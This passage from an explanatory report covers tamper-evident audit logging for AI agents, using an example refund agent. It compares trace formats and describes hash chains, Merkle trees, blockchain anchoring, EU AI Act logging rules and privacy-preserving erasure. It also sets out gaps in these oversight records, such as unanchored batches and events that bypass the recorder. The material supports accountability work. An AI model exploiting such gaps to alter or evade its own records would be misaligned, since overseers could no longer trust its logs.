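OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software, divides a run into timed steps called spans. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls, agents and tool calls. For o17, they would produce a more detailed version of the time-ordered log, showing how long each lookup took. A developer can attach extra fields for rules and premises, but the shop would again have to define what those fields mean.

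An Agent Execution Record has fields for the agent's reasons, where the agent writes down what it intended, observed and concluded at each step. The record also contains each version of the agent's plan, the steps that support its final verdict, the hypotheses it rejected, and the chain of people and systems that gave it authority. In Vispute and Kadam's example, an agent investigates a failed database connection. It rules out the network's address system as the cause, finds that one server is down, and revises its plan to find out why.

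Vispute and Kadam argue that such reasons need their own fields because two runs can make identical tool calls for different reasons. This is again the problem of reliance, which the format doesn't solve because the agent supplies the reasons itself. They acknowledge this and plan to have experts rate a sample. The rejected hypotheses also aren't alternative grounds, since Bo's approval would have justified the refund whether or not the agent considered it.

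In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) record the action the model proposed, the policy version, the verdict of the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, which they consider too unstable and too sensitive to log. The record also has no field for the derivation behind the verdict.

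| Format | Rules | Alternative grounds | Links between items |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV, PROV-AGENT | can be stored as artifacts | by private convention | use, generation, derivation |
| OpenTelemetry | in extra fields | in extra fields | one step contains another |
| Agent Execution Records | no field for policy rules | rejected hypotheses only | the agent's stated reasons |
| Agent Flight Recorder | policy version and verdict | no | order, sources, delegation |
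| Mangle's proof facts | yes | yes, if the user asks for several proofs | rule applications |

The shop could use both by recording the run with OpenTelemetry and attaching the identifier of a stored Datalog proof to the span for the payment.

Fixed fields of any kind make a log easier to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. They wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller difference.

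### Measuring the quality of a record

Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmarks and datasets in their survey of agent tracing, and none of them tests the full chain from evidence through tools and memory to an action and its repair. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

They also list four measures that researchers need but have not yet defined precisely. Trace completeness is the share of real events and links that the record contains. It is difficult to measure because nobody can count what the record left out, except in a test environment that logs everything separately. Dependency coverage is the share of real influences that the record contains. Measuring it requires rerunning the agent once for each possible influence. Temporal consistency is the easiest to check because the check requires only the record. For example,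 a program can search for facts that the engine used after somebody withdrew them.

The fourth measure, provenance accuracy, is the share of recorded links that are correct. It is hard to score because one run can have several defensible graphs. Wang and colleagues note that scoring a record against the smallest graph that explains the outcome discards real cases of overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. For o17, the smallest graph would leave out either the damage report or the approval.

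Another suggestion is to accept any graph from an agreed set. Datalog supplies such a set for the part of a decision that follows explicit rules, because the rules determine which proofs are valid. Human annotators would still have to agree on the set for the link from the email to f2.

### Hash chains and outside anchors

Suppose Dee's bank disputes the refund and the shop hands over its log. The shop wrote that log and could have changed it. Wang and colleagues found little reported protection against such changes. The systems they reviewed write logs that the operator could later edit, shorten or reorder. This is fine for debugging, where the same people write and read the log, but in an audit the readers are usually different people.

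A hash chain makes changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i,\ h_{i-1})$$

If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. The last entry has no successor, so a change there goes unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and checking the hash chain alone detected nine of each.

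To close this gap, the Flight Recorder also processes entries in batches of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then the resulting hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This forms a Merkle tree, whose root is the final hash. With the roots, the recorder detected all the edits and deletions. The tree also lets the shop prove to the bank that a batch contains the payment for o17 by revealing at most seven other hashes, without showing other customers' entries.

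None of this stops an operator who rewrites an entry and then recomputes every later hash and root, because the new log is consistent. Detecting the change requires comparing the log with something outside the operator's control, so the Flight Recorder publishes a 32-byte hash for each batch on a public blockchain. In the tests, the recorder detected none of the rewritten logs without this anchor and all of them with it.

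The full system adds little overhead. It took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to sign the hash for publication. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $6,900 on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

If the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds produce five events each, anchoring would cost about $1.15 a month. A batch would fill roughly every 86 minutes, and until then an insider could alter its entries unnoticed. Batches of ten events would fill in about nine minutes, but anchoring them would cost $11.50 a month. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that a blockchain is worth using mainly when the parties can't agree on anyone to trust. A shop and its auditor could use a timestamping service instead, or the shop could send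 the auditor each hash.

Anchoring a record helps the reviewer mainly by protecting against reasons added later. If Bo approved the refund only after the payment, the shop could not replace the damage proof in the anchored record with the approval proof.

But the anchor doesn't guarantee that an entry is true. If the model misread the email at 09:02, the chain preserves the mistake. An attacker who takes control of the computer can write false entries from then on, and the chain will protect those too. The chain also can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

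### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The original 2024 text also requires the providers and users of such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

As of December 2026, these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that are subject to EU safety law.

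A refund agent for lamps probably isn't a high-risk system, but an agent that applied similar rules to loan applications might well be. Its developers don't yet have detailed standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management, was finished.

Article 12 requires a record of events but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, does not require cryptographic protection. A list of timestamped tool calls might therefore comply, even without rules or proofs.

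Voluntary international recommendations from 2026 go further, stating that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions as well as its actions. They call for developers to log the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced the agent, and for organizations that use agents to protect the logs against tampering. Entries about influence should be labelled "tested" or "stated".

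### Full records and the right to deletion

The record for o17 contains Dee's name, order and account number, and the stored session contains Dee's email. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions that include legal duties to keep records. This right conflicts with the purpose of a hash chain, which is to make deletions noticeable.

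The Flight Recorder reduces the conflict by keeping the contents of events out of the chain, which holds only hashes and basic data such as the time and the name of the tool. The contents are stored separately, and each event is encrypted with its own key. During an audit, the shop can hand over only the keys for the events around o17. To erase an event, the shop makes its key unavailable, so the contents become unreadable but the chain remains intact.

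To erase one event, the shop would have to destroy the batch key as well as the event's own key, because the recorder calculates all the keys in a batch from the batch key and could calculate the deleted one again. If the shop wanted to keep the other 99 events, it would first have to give them new keys. A separate random key for each customer would be simpler in this respect, because the shop could erase everything about Dee by destroying Dee's key.

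Someone can still use the remaining hashes to confirm a guess. Anyone who suspects that an entry says `flagged(dee)` can hash that text and compare. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing and encrypting the number along with the entry. The times and tool names stay readable, though, and may be enough to identify a customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the law in every case.

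Erasing the email also removes evidence, because nobody can then check whether f2 was right or rerun the model on the same input. Wang and colleagues note that limiting what a log reveals can remove the information a verifier needs, and suggest protecting only the structure of the trace.

The structure of a Datalog proof is worth keeping because it can be checked without the original names. If the shop replaces every name consistently, so that o17 becomes x1 and Dee becomes x2, each step still matches its rule, provided the rules don't mention particular customers or orders. Years later, a checker can still confirm that the recorded conclusion followed from the recorded premises under version 3 of r1, but can no longer confirm that the premises were true. The shop could therefore delete the email once the dispute period ends and keep the renamed proof for longer.

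Checking that a fact is missing raises its own privacy problem. To verify that Dee had no fraud flag, an auditor would ordinarily need the whole list of flagged customers. Instead, the fraud desk can sort the list by account number, publish the root of its Merkle tree, and show the auditor only the two neighbouring entries that Dee's number would fall between.
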